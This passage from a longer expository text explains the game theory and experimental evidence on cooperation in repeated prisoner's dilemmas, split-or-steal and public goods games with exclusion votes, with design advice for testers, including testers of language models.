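These group thresholds assume that everyone retaliates forever after a single defection, so one accidental steal can end cooperation for good. If one of four players steals and the other three steal in response, they also destroy the pots they could have shared. If only one of them retaliates, the other two also lose their shares and may mistake the punishment for a second offence.

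If the organiser announces only how many players stole, the collective threat still works, because it requires only that everyone learns that somebody stole. But players cannot use a milder punishment that spares the innocent, because they do not know who stole. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of theoretical models, likewise emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which punishments are feasible.

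A designer can solve the problem by giving each player a separate move for each opponent. Four players then play six prisoner's dilemmas at once, with each player in three of them, and a victim can defect against the culprit while cooperating with the other two. Each pair has the ordinary two-player threshold regardless of group size, which is 0.5 with the payoffs above.

Punishment by bystanders does not lower that threshold any further, because a player who expects all three opponents to punish her after one defection may as well defect against all three at once, which triples both her gain and her loss. It does lower the δ needed to make exploiting just one victim unprofitable.

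The drawback of separate moves is that players no longer share a common pot. Each defection harms one identifiable person, so the game lacks the diffuse harm and possible anonymity that Dawes thought distinguished large dilemmas from two-player ones.

### Why a known last round unravels cooperation

Now suppose that two players play a strict prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds. A standard argument, called *backward induction*, concludes that they will defect in all ten. It needs several premises:

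1. Both players know that round 10 is the last.
2. Each cares only about her own points, and defection earns more in a single round whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect in round 10, regardless of what has happened before.
3. Each knows that the other will reason this way. In round 9, they can see that nothing they do will affect round 10, so they have no reason to hold back and both defect.
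4. Each knows that the other knows this, and so on for as many steps as there are earlier rounds. The same reasoning then applies to round 8, round 7 and back to round 1.
5. The players keep these beliefs whatever they see. Even after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each remains certain that the other is about to defect.

The result is the game's only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does. This requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

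The first two premises describe the game and the players' motives, and a designer can try to arrange them. The others are harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rabinowicz and others object to the fifth because a player who has watched her opponent cooperate eight times has seen evidence against the theory she is supposed to keep believing.

A small doubt about the opponent can stop the unravelling. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) showed that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain the cooperation that experimenters observe. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, suppose Row thinks that Column plays grim trigger with probability x and otherwise always defects. Over N rounds, Row can either cooperate until the last round, switching to defection earlier if Column defects, or defect throughout. Cooperating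 earns her 2N − 2 points more against grim trigger and 1 point less against constant defection. She should therefore cooperate at the start if x is above 1/(2N − 1), which is 1/3 for two rounds and 1/19 for ten. A selfish Column who understands this has a reason to imitate grim trigger for a while, which makes early cooperation even more likely.

Hiding the exact number of rounds isn't enough to avoid the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, it also applies if the players share knowledge of some upper limit, because they would defect in the last possible round and could reason back from there. An instruction such as "the game will end at random, after at most 20 rounds" therefore has the same problem, at least for players who reason that far.

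Having no upper limit on the number of rounds isn't always enough to sustain cooperation either. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of another round, δ, starts high and falls towards one half without reaching it. With R = 2 and P = 0, cooperation is possible if T = 4, but if T = 5 the only equilibrium payoff is that of constant defection. The threshold formula gives 0.5 for T = 4, and δ always stays above that. For T = 5 it gives 0.6, and δ eventually drops below that, so cooperation must stop at some point, which removes the reason to cooperate in earlier rounds too.

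### Why split-or-steal can escape

Premise 2 fails in split-or-steal, where stealing only weakly dominates splitting. The final round has several equilibria, so the players can let their earlier behaviour determine whether Row takes the pot, Column takes it, or both steal and get nothing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia is mistaken in describing mutual defection as the only equilibrium when P = S.)

In a game with a known number of rounds, each with a new pot of 100, two players can plan to split in every round but the last. Before the last round, they toss a fair coin in public; the winner steals and the loser splits, so each expects 50. If either player steals earlier, the other steals in every remaining round, and the thief gets nothing more.

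With two rounds, a player who follows the plan gets 50 from the first pot and expects 50 from the second. If she steals the first pot, she gets 100 and nothing from the second, so she neither gains nor loses on average by deviating. With three rounds, following the plan earns 150 on average, while stealing in the first round earns only 100. Waiting until the second round to steal earns 50 + 100 = 150, the same as following the plan.

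The tie always falls in the second-to-last round. A player who dislikes risk would steal there, because a guaranteed 100 may look better than an even chance of 50 or 150. A designer who wants splitting to be clearly better can enlarge the last pot. If that pot holds 120, following the plan from the second-to-last round is worth 110 on average.

In a three-round game, the players can also avoid the tie and the risk by themselves if they split the first pot, then let one player take the second and the other take the third. Each finishes with a certain 150, compared with 100 for stealing at the start. Two of the six moves are steals, but both players agreed to them, so a tester who scored every late steal as a betrayal would mistake their cooperation for betrayal.

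*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves the general result that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any outcome that is feasible and gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. In Benoit and Krishna's 1998 restatement, the main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single-round game, which are 100 and 0 in split-or-steal. Players can use the better equilibrium to reward good behaviour and the worse one to punish bad behaviour, which is enough to stop the unravelling near the end. They can enforce cooperation in earlier rounds with threats that they carry out before the game ends.

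Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, refined the condition. It can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at first, if the others can use threats against her to create two payoffs for a second player, and so on through the group. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, no player has two equilibrium payoffs, so this process cannot start.

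The escape depends on the victim continuing to split even though she gains nothing by it. The player who loses the coin toss gets zero either way. If she steals out of spite, she destroys the winner's prize, and a player who expects this has less reason to behave well earlier. In the turn-taking version, let k be the probability that a player splits when it is the other's turn to take the pot. The plan is then worth 50 + 100k, so it beats an early steal only if k is above one half. A player who dislikes being duped, like Ibrahim of *Golden Balls*, would be a poor partner for this plan.

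The loser's choice also depends on the winner not making a mistake. If the winner has just a 2 per cent chance of splitting by accident, the loser earns an extra point on average by stealing. A theorist who assumes that nobody plays a weakly dominated action would therefore reject the plan and predict stealing throughout.

Once P exceeds S, the loser strictly prefers to steal. If two stealers get 20 each, the loser gains 20 by stealing, the winner knows it, and both steal in the last round whatever happened earlier. The last round can then no longer reward or punish earlier play, so players have no reason to cooperate in the earlier rounds either, as in any other strict prisoner's dilemma. In theory a gain of one point has the same effect as a gain of 20, but in practice players who don't mind giving up one point could still follow the plan. Benoît and Krishna show that long games again allow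 a wide range of outcomes when players accept slightly less than their best payoff.

Changing P from 0 to a small positive number, perhaps to make stealing strictly dominant, therefore removes a class of cooperative equilibria from any version of the game with a known end. The example game keeps P = S in its final choice, so players who care only about points may still contribute even when the number of rounds is fixed.

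### What people do in repeated dilemmas

People respond to the threshold for δ, but reaching it does not make most of them cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played several repeated games under the same conditions, mostly with random endings, though some treatments had only a single round. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a game:

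| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ at or above the threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |

When δ was too low, cooperation fell sharply with experience. When δ was high enough, average cooperation hardly changed, because the average included some treatments where nearly everyone cooperated and some where almost nobody did. About three-quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, but the main results also held in the other researchers' data.

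The threshold formula leaves out S, the sucker's payoff, which matters a good deal. In one treatment, cooperation was very low even though δ was 0.75 and the threshold was only 0.5. A lone cooperator lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation gained, and subjects could not be sure that their partner would cooperate, so the possible loss affected their choices.

Dal Bó and Fréchette take account of this doubt by supposing that a player thinks her opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. She then does better with grim trigger when

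δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The numerator of this second threshold is greed plus fear. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. In the pooled data, first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game was 63 per cent in treatments that met the condition and 20 per cent in those that did not. Even so, cooperation stayed low in some treatments that met it, and was high only where a player needed very little confidence that her partner would cooperate. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with a δ of 0.6, cooperation is worthwhile if she thinks her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to play grim trigger. With a δ of 0.75, the minimum likelihood is 20 per cent.

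Two-player split-or-steal has no fear term, so both thresholds for δ are 0.5. When δ is above 0.5, even a small chance that the opponent will cooperate makes splitting worthwhile, because a player loses nothing by splitting against someone who always steals. Repeated split-or-steal should therefore produce more cooperation than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same greed and the same δ. The survey does not test this prediction, because P was above S in every treatment it covered.

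Experience changes the results so much that a tester who runs only one game per player may draw the wrong conclusion. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in players' first game and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. Early experiments, in which subjects played only one game at each δ, had found that δ had a modest effect. A language model that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones may behave more like a first-time player.

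The previous game also affects how subjects start the next one. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their last partner had done so, even though they usually faced someone new. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate at the start after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5. Two groups with the same δ can therefore come to cooperate at different rates because one happened to have longer games. A tester can prevent this by drawing the game lengths in advance and using the same sequence for every group.

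The evidence on whether a known ending reduces cooperation is more mixed. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared randomly ending games with fixed-length games of the same expected length, and subjects cooperated significantly more in the random ones. But the survey cites a public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which random endings did not raise contributions overall. Contributions did fall more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed, and a collapse near the end seems typical of fixed-length games.

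People do not reason all the way back from the last round, at least at first. Backward induction predicts defection from the start in any fixed-length prisoner's dilemma, whatever its payoffs, but Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the game's parameters significantly affected initial cooperation. Their subjects' behaviour fits doubts about the opponent better than the certainty that backward induction requires. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected their opponents to do. The players' expectations were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with fixed and random endings.

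All these experiments leave it unclear whether a player defects because she distrusts her partner or because she has misjudged her own interest. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) ruled out distrust by having 100 students play 24 repeated games against a computer program that they were told played grim trigger. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, defecting against a cooperator 120 and mutual defection 30, which gives a threshold for δ of 45/90, or 0.5. The best policy was to cooperate throughout when δ was 0.67 or 0.7 and to defect throughout in the other games, where δ was 0.4 or lower.

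The students responded strongly to δ, cooperating in 9.5 per cent of first rounds when it was 0.1 and in 76 per cent when it was 0.7. But only two of the 100 followed the best policy in every game, and 65 per cent of all choices agreed with it. The students cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, when 33 per cent would have been best. Kindness towards the program probably doesn't explain the excess. More than half of the students also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points, because the program kept defecting once a student had defected.

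Some students cooperated at first and defected later, apparently trying to guess the last round and take 120 points before the program could respond. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". Sniping cannot be the best policy when δ is constant, because the game is no more likely to end after the fifth round than after the first. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but more likely to snipe. A player who defects late in a game with a random ending may therefore be deliberately gambling on timing, even when she has nothing to retaliate for and no reason to fear a defection.

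## Voting and exclusion

Players who share a common pot can vote to remove a defector and go on cooperating without her. But they may also vote someone out just to have fewer people to share with. Exclusion punishes a defector when it takes away her future earnings, but it can also be a form of competition when it removes a rival for a prize. The payoffs determine which of these matters to a selfish voter.

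### Punishment and competition

Suppose five players share a fixed pot of 100 points equally, so each gets 20. If they remove one player, the other four get 25 each. They gain the same amount however the removed player behaved, so a selfish player will vote to remove anyone except herself.

In a public goods game, the effect of excluding a player depends on whether that player contributed. In a simple example, five players have 10 points each, and the organiser doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. If everyone contributes all their points, each player ends with 20. Removing one of them leaves a pool of 80 for four people, which is still 20 each. If one of the five is a *free-rider*, who takes a share without contributing, the pool of 80 is divided among five people and each contributor gets only 16. Removing the free-rider brings the contributors back to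 20.

In this version, each player's share equals the multiplier times the average contribution, so removing a player benefits the others if and only if that player contributed less than average. Selfish voters therefore have the same targets as voters who want to punish defection.

In a common variant, each contributed point pays every player a fixed amount, regardless of group size. The table shows what a contributor earns in one round under this variant and under the fixed pot when four of the five players contribute.

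| Player removed | Fixed pot of 100 | Pool doubled and divided equally | Each point pays everyone 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| The free-rider | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| A contributor | 25 | 15 | 12 |

When each player's return from a contribution is fixed, removing a free-rider raises the others' payoffs only if fear of being voted out makes other players contribute more.

The example game mixes the two motives. At the first vote, players have a reason to keep contributors in the game, because each contribution in the next round adds 20 points to the pot. At the second vote, contributions are over, and players care about how their remaining opponent will choose in the final. A player can't win any of the pot against a stealer, so even a selfish player wants to face someone who will split. A reputation for cooperating therefore protects a player in both votes, if the others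 believe it. If the final were a contest of skill, each voter would want to remove the strongest rival.

### The rules of the vote

The rules vary widely between games. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), students could expel members of their group. *Testing Theories of Discrimination* (Levitt, 2003) analyses the American quiz show *The Weakest Link*, whose contestants answer questions to build up a prize and vote out one player a round until the last two compete for all of it.

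| | Example game | Cinyabuguma and colleagues | *The Weakest Link* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | The most | Half the group | The most |
| Must someone leave? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What players see | Left open | Vote totals | Who voted for whom |
| Ties | Random draw | No tie-break needed | The round's best player decides |
| Cost of voting | None | A small charge if the vote succeeds | None |
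| What the removed player gets | The points she kept | Earlier earnings and a place in a poorer group | Nothing |

In all three, everyone still in the group votes, no newcomer replaces the removed player, and she has no say in what happens later.

Whether each vote must remove someone is probably the most important design choice. In the example game, the group votes out one player after each round of contributions, even if everyone has contributed. If four contributors vote at random, each has a one in four chance of leaving with nothing, so contributing can't make a player safe. If removal requires half the group's votes, all the contributors can stay.

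A higher threshold also helps defectors protect each other. When removal takes three votes out of four, two defectors can block it by refusing to vote against each other. The designer could prevent this by letting only contributors vote, which would give players another reason to contribute.

Open votes encourage revenge. Levitt found that contestants received 0.09 to 0.27 extra votes for each opponent they had previously tried and failed to remove, compared with an average of one vote per player per round. Finalists on *Golden Balls* also held it against an opponent who had voted to remove them. Players who fear revenge do best to vote against whoever is likely to leave anyway, even if they would prefer to remove someone else. Secret votes remove this fear, but allies cannot check whether a partner voted as promised. The organiser should record individual votes in either case, because breaking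 a promise about a vote is a betrayal even if the victim never finds out.

The tie rule can reward good behaviour. When three players are left and one of them decides ties, she leaves only if both others vote against her. On *The Weakest Link*, the player who answered best in the round decides ties, and Levitt points out that this makes voting against a strong player risky. In a public goods game, letting the largest contributor decide ties would make voting against her similarly risky.

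If players are charged points to vote for a removal, someone who cares only about points will vote only if the removal brings her more than the charge. The votes still cast are therefore better evidence of a wish to punish. The drawback is that selfish players can no longer threaten each other credibly. Without the charge, a selfish player loses no points by voting against a free-rider when returns are fixed, so she can carry out the threat.

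The severity of the punishment depends on what the removed player keeps, and the example game wrongly punishes contributors more than free-riders. Both lose their chance at the pot, but a contributor who loses the first vote leaves with nothing, while a free-rider leaves with 10 points. The organiser could correct this by refunding removed players' contributions or by confiscating the points they kept.

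Replacing each removed player with a newcomer takes away the competitive motive, since five people still share the pot of 100. It is still worth removing a free-rider if the newcomer is likely to contribute more, but the newcomer has no record in the game for the others to judge her by.

Removed players can also influence who wins. On the television show *Survivor*, as *Surviving Surveillance* describes, the last eight to ten players to be voted out form a jury that chooses the winner. Finalists need the votes of people they helped to remove, and the fan site Rob Has a Website advises players to stay on good terms with them. Jurors can no longer win anything, so they lose nothing by punishing a betrayal. This threat may also discourage players from voting against a defector who will later sit on the jury.

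The designer can also let the players decide whether to have a vote. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, groups choose whether to allow exclusion, in a free version and a costly one.

### Who goes next

A player who helps to remove someone may be removed next. Suppose four players who care only about points have a fixed pot of 120 points. They can stop at any time and share the pot equally, or remove someone if more than half of them agree.

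If two players remain, each gets 60 and neither can outvote the other. A group of three won't last, because any two of them can raise their shares from 40 to 60 by voting out the third, and they are then safe from each other.

Four players get 30 each if they stop removing players. Three of them could remove the fourth, but one of those three would be removed next. If everyone expects that to be the one who has contributed least, that player will refuse to join, since she would end up with nothing instead of 30. Any three players include a lowest contributor, so all four stay.

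If nobody can tell who would be next, each of the three players has a two in three chance of ending up with 60. The average is 40, which is more than 30, so players who don't mind the risk will go ahead. The organiser may therefore protect the whole group, including the player at the bottom, by publishing a ranking of contributions.

These results reverse if the highest-ranked player still in the game decides ties. When two players remain, the higher-ranked one removes the other and takes all 120 points. In a group of three, the lower-ranked member of any possible pair will therefore refuse to help remove the third player, because she would be removed next. All three stay and get 40 points each. Since a group of three is stable, three of the original four players can safely remove the fourth and raise their shares from 30 to 40 points.

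Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, develop a general theory of how coalitions form when players can remove one another. In their model, players differ in power, removed players never return, and players cannot make binding promises not to turn on their allies. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller coalition that is both powerful enough to take over and self-enforcing itself. To find the self-enforcing coalitions, one starts with single players and works up through larger groups.

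For equal players who need a strict majority, the self-enforcing group sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If one player always has a casting vote, they are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Adding one player to a stable group can therefore make it unstable.

The theory also shows how the strongest player can be the one removed. Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker, so all three stay. If a player with a power of 10 joins, the other three can remove her, because they have a combined power of 12 and are safe from each other once she is gone.

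These predictions assume that players look several votes ahead and expect the others to do the same. Even if they do, theory may not predict who is voted out. In *Strategic Voting in TV Game Show "The Weakest Link"*, Yuan models the three-player vote, including the case where a second move breaks ties, and finds that equilibria can support every outcome observed on the show. To learn why a player voted as she did, a tester should therefore ask whom she expected the others to vote for.

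In the example game, the players can't stop early because someone must leave after each of the two rounds. A reliable ally helps a player most. Two players who vote together will remove their target in the first vote unless the other two also agree on a target, in which case a random draw decides. In the second vote, the two allies always have a majority of the three votes. If the other two fail to coordinate, the allies can keep their own points in both rounds and still reach the final, so the vote gives them no reason to contribute.

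### Experiments with expulsion

Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested whether the threat of expulsion makes people contribute. Their 128 subjects played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds, and everyone knew which round was the last. In each round, a player received 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to each member of the group. Each player would earn 32 a round if everyone contributed everything, but a lone free-rider would earn 40.

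In the expulsion treatments, players saw what each person had contributed, then could vote against as many others as they liked. Anyone who received votes from at least half the group moved to a second group for the rest of the 15 rounds. Expelled players received only 5 experimental dollars a round and could not vote. Each player who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 experimental dollars, or about one US cent.

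A player expelled on her own would make 5 dollars a round instead of 32. By free-riding once, she would gain 8 dollars and then lose 27 in every later round, as long as the others kept cooperating. Expulsion is a much weaker threat near the end of the game. If she expects everyone to keep their money in round 15, being expelled after round 14 costs her only 5 dollars, which is less than the 8 she gains by free-riding in round 14.

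Selfish players should not have believed the threat of expulsion. With a fixed return, removing a free-rider gained the voters nothing directly, and they had to pay the charge. The vote after round 14 was the last, so expelling someone then could not deter free-riding in later votes, and a selfish player would not have paid for it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Cinyabuguma and colleagues contrast this with a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which expelling someone is free, and cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has a known end.

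The subjects did expel people, and contributions rose:

| Treatment | Contributions in round 1 | Contributions later | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in round 3, 8% in round 15 | – |
| Expulsion, after playing without it | 83% | About 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion from the start | 87% | 90–94% up to round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion for a second time | 95% | 100% in rounds 10–13 | 1.25 |

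The percentages for the expulsion treatments cover only the players who had not been expelled. The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, because neither set of subjects had played before. Those who faced expulsion contributed 20 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had been voted out. Average earnings were also higher in all 12 plays with expulsion than in all four without it, even counting the low earnings of expelled players.

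Every expelled player was either the group's lowest contributor or a next-lowest contributor expelled along with the lowest. Most of them had contributed something in the round before they were expelled, just over 6 dollars on average. If they had kept contributing that much, each remaining member would have received about 1.20 dollars more per round. The groups lost some income by expelling partial contributors, but they gained more than they lost because the remaining members contributed more.

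Votes that fell short of an expulsion acted as warnings. In regressions, each vote against a player was associated with that player contributing about 0.4 dollars more in the next round. A few subjects voted against high contributors, but never enough of them to expel one. Subjects who contributed less on average cast more votes against low contributors, so voting against free-riders is a poor measure of how cooperative a player is.

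Contributions collapsed in round 15, which had no vote after it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the threat of expulsion had kept players from developing trust. The final choice in the example game also comes after the last vote, so generous contributions before that vote may be weak evidence of whether a finalist will split.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, subjects also played 15 rounds but could vote to expel each other only once, after round 5. In one version, they voted again after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and this threat raised contributions before the second vote. This fits the collapse in the earlier experiment, since people in both experiments gave more while they still faced a vote.

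### When strong players are a threat

*The Weakest Link* is a better guide to competition, because only one contestant wins anything. Selfish contestants should vote out weak players in the early rounds, because correct answers build up the prize they all hope to win. By the last vote, they should remove strong players, who are now dangerous opponents.

Levitt tested this on 161 episodes with 3,273 votes. In the early rounds, contestants one standard deviation below average in correct answers received about one more vote than those one standard deviation above. By the last vote, contestants' records in previous rounds made no difference, but those who had just played badly still received slightly more votes.

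The expected reversal is clearer among players with doctorates. They received about 0.25 fewer votes a round than other contestants early on, but about 0.15 more in the last vote, after Levitt allowed for how well they had answered. The other contestants seem to have taken the title as a sign of strength and voted against them once strong players became a threat. Fewer than 4 per cent of contestants had doctorates, so the estimates are rough.

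In *Games and Discrimination*, Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2005) study 103 episodes and question whether the incentives reverse at all. In the first round of the daily show, contestants voted off the weakest player more than 50 per cent of the time and the strongest 4 per cent. The gap narrowed in later rounds, but the strongest player was never more likely to be voted off than the weakest. They note that the last two contestants usually played another round together to build up the prize, so each still had reason to want a capable partner.

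Levitt's figures suggest that the incentive reverses, at least on the prime-time show. The median prize there was about $80,000, and he calculates that a contestant who answers 70 per cent of questions correctly beats one who answers 50 per cent about four times in five. She would beat an equal half the time, so facing the weaker opponent instead is worth about 30 per cent of the prize, or $24,000. The weaker partner would miss one extra question in five, and Levitt estimates that a correct answer is worth at least roughly $3,500. Contestants therefore seem to have passed up an advantage. Levitt suggests that they may have misjudged who was strongest or given in to the host, who urged them to vote off the weakest player and often singled out those who didn't.

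Février and Linnemer point out in *Strengths of the Weakest-Link* that players who expect the best among them to be voted out have a reason to stop answering correctly, and then the prize never grows. Their model has one equilibrium in which players stay silent and another in which they answer whenever they can. On the French quiz show, however, contestants answered truthfully and voted against the weakest. A contribution game has the same weakness if players see large contributors as rivals, because contributing little is then safest.

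Players may also waste money trying to look strong. On *The Weakest Link*, a contestant can bank the money from a run of correct answers before hearing the next question, or risk it for a larger sum. *Signaling strength?* reports that better banking decisions could have raised average earnings by at least 17 per cent. It favours the explanation that contestants took risks to persuade the others that they were more capable than they were. In the example game, a player might likewise contribute to impress voters even when she expects to lose the points.

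Some votes have little to do with either punishment or competition. The University of Lincoln's *Love thy neighbour* (2012) found that players on *The Weakest Link* tended not to vote against the person next to them when no contestant was clearly the worst. Both men and women in that study were also more likely to vote off a woman. Antonovics and colleagues instead found that women voted disproportionately against men in the first round. Among six equally good players, three of each sex, a woman had a 23 per cent chance of voting against any given man and a 15 per cent chance of voting against any given woman. *Surviving Racism and Sexism*, which covers 731 *Survivor* contestants, reports that women were more likely than men to be the first person their team voted out.

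The studies differ on which sex is at a disadvantage, but in each, votes depended on something other than how the players played. Testers can reduce such effects by randomly assigning names and ballot positions, whether the voters are people or language models.

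## When the payoffs make cooperation unprofitable

When votes depend on sex or seating, cooperating does not protect a player from exclusion, so she loses one selfish reason to cooperate. Whether she has any other reason depends on the rest of the payoffs. It also depends on what "unprofitable" means. Cooperation can fail to pay for one player in the current round, for one player over the whole game, or for the group:

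| Game | Pays a player this round? | Pays a player over the whole game? | Pays the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | No | No | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, random ending, high δ | No | Yes, if the others retaliate | Yes |
| Constant-sum game between two players | No | No | No |

A small temptation is enough to make cooperation unprofitable in a single round, even when the group has a lot to gain. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent earns the lower of the two numbers, plus 4 points if it alone chose that number or 2 if both did. If both choose 7, each earns 9. If one drops to 6, it earns 10 and the other earns 6. Whenever both choose the same number above 0, either can gain a point by dropping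 one level, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2 each.

If the same two agents meet repeatedly, the threshold for δ is (10 − 9)/(10 − 2), or 0.125. The same payoffs therefore make high quality unprofitable in a single round but easy to sustain over several.

### Raising the temptation

A designer who wants cooperation not to pay might start by raising T. In an open-ended game this is not enough, because the grim-trigger threshold (T − R)/(T − P) stays below 1 whenever R exceeds P. With R = 3 and P = 1, it rises like this:

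| T | Threshold for δ | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 499.5 |

A larger temptation requires a longer game, but some δ is always high enough to sustain cooperation. The last column, (T − P)/(R − P), is a defector's immediate gain divided by the gain from mutual cooperation in each round, both measured relative to joint defection.

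Raising T alone also makes it profitable to take turns defecting. With T = 100 and S = 0, two players who alternate each average 50 points a round. The designer can prevent this by also lowering S, which leaves the grim-trigger threshold unchanged but means that players score less when they cooperate and their partner defects.

### Removing the joint gain

If R equals P, the threshold for the continuation probability is 1, which no game that might end can reach. If R is below P, the threshold is above 1. In a public goods game, the designer can remove the joint gain by setting the multiplier to 1, so that contributions only redistribute points. In split-or-steal, she can do the same by letting several stealers share the whole pot.

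A designer can also remove the gain from mutual cooperation without changing the points, by rewarding only the player who finishes first. Suppose two players play one round of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game for a single prize, with a coin toss to settle ties. Each player has a one-half chance of the prize if both cooperate or both defect, while a lone defector wins for certain. The points still form a prisoner's dilemma, but the chances of winning form a constant-sum game.

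When players compete for rank, they can't all gain by cooperating, but if there are more than two players, an alliance can gain at the others' expense. If four players all defect, each has a one-quarter chance of finishing first and winning the prize. If two of them instead cooperate with each other and defect against the rest, both pull ahead, and each then has a one-half chance. To prevent this, a designer has to stop allies from recognising each other or from treating each other differently from the other players.

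Removing the joint gain works even when the usual argument for defection is disputed. Software is easy to copy, so an AI agent may face an opponent that reasons exactly as it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that *evidential decision theory* favours cooperation in this case, because it judges an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. *Causal decision theory* still favours defection, because it counts only what an action causes.

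Let c be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the player, whichever she makes. An evidential reasoner prefers to cooperate when

c × (R − P) > (1 − c) × (T − S).

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, she cooperates if c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In split-or-steal, she splits if c is above two-thirds. If R equals P, the left side is zero and she never has a reason to cooperate, even with a near-perfect copy. A tester who plays a language model against itself can therefore avoid this dispute by using a game with no joint gain.

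Players that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, neither gains by submitting a different one, even if the game lasts only one round. The arrangement is fragile because a trivial difference between the two programs makes both players defect.

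### Limiting the number of rounds

Cooperation is unprofitable over the whole game if δ is low, or if players know which round is last and defection strictly dominates in each round. In both cases the group would still gain by cooperating, so the game remains a social dilemma.

The argument from a known last round is weak in long games because the amounts at stake are small. If a player's partner in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game follows grim trigger for ten rounds, cooperating throughout earns her 30 points, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32. Over a hundred rounds, the totals are 300 and 302. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker kind of equilibrium, the *epsilon equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy. Cooperation in all but the last few rounds of a long game meets this condition. In a single round against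 a cooperator, by contrast, defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5. Using few rounds therefore makes the loss from cooperating more noticeable.

Designers should also avoid values of δ close to a threshold. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn from each other about defections. As the model's parameters change gradually, the largest set of players who can sustain cooperation suddenly drops from everyone to nobody. Real players probably change their behavior less abruptly, but near such a point a small misunderstanding about the rules could change the best strategy.

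### Removing players at random

When players are excluded for reasons unrelated to their conduct, cooperators as well as defectors can expect fewer future rounds. In split-or-steal, this alone can make steady splitting unprofitable, however long the game lasts.

Suppose n players face a new pot of V in each round, and several stealers get nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, and the organiser picks one of the n players by lot and replaces her with a newcomer. A player takes part in the next round with probability

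δ × (1 − 1/n).

This is her effective patience. If everyone splits in every round, she expects (V/n)/(1 − δ(1 − 1/n)) in total. If she steals, she takes V at once, and the worst the others can do is steal in every later round, which leaves her with nothing more. Splitting is at least as good only when

δ × (1 − 1/n) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

That requires δ to be 1. In any game that might end, effective patience is below the threshold, whatever the number of players.

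Even if the game never ended, a player would expect to last n rounds and collect V/n in each, for a total of V, which she could get immediately by stealing. With four players and a pot of 100, splitting is worth 77 points when δ is 0.9 and 97 when δ is 0.99, compared with 100 for a steal.

The result is similar if the organiser removes players without replacing them. Suppose four players face three pots of 100 points, and one player leaves at random after each of the first two. The shares grow as players leave, but each player's chance of still being in the game falls in proportion. If everyone shares, a player therefore expects 25 points from each pot, or 75 in total, which is less than the 100 she would get by stealing the first pot.

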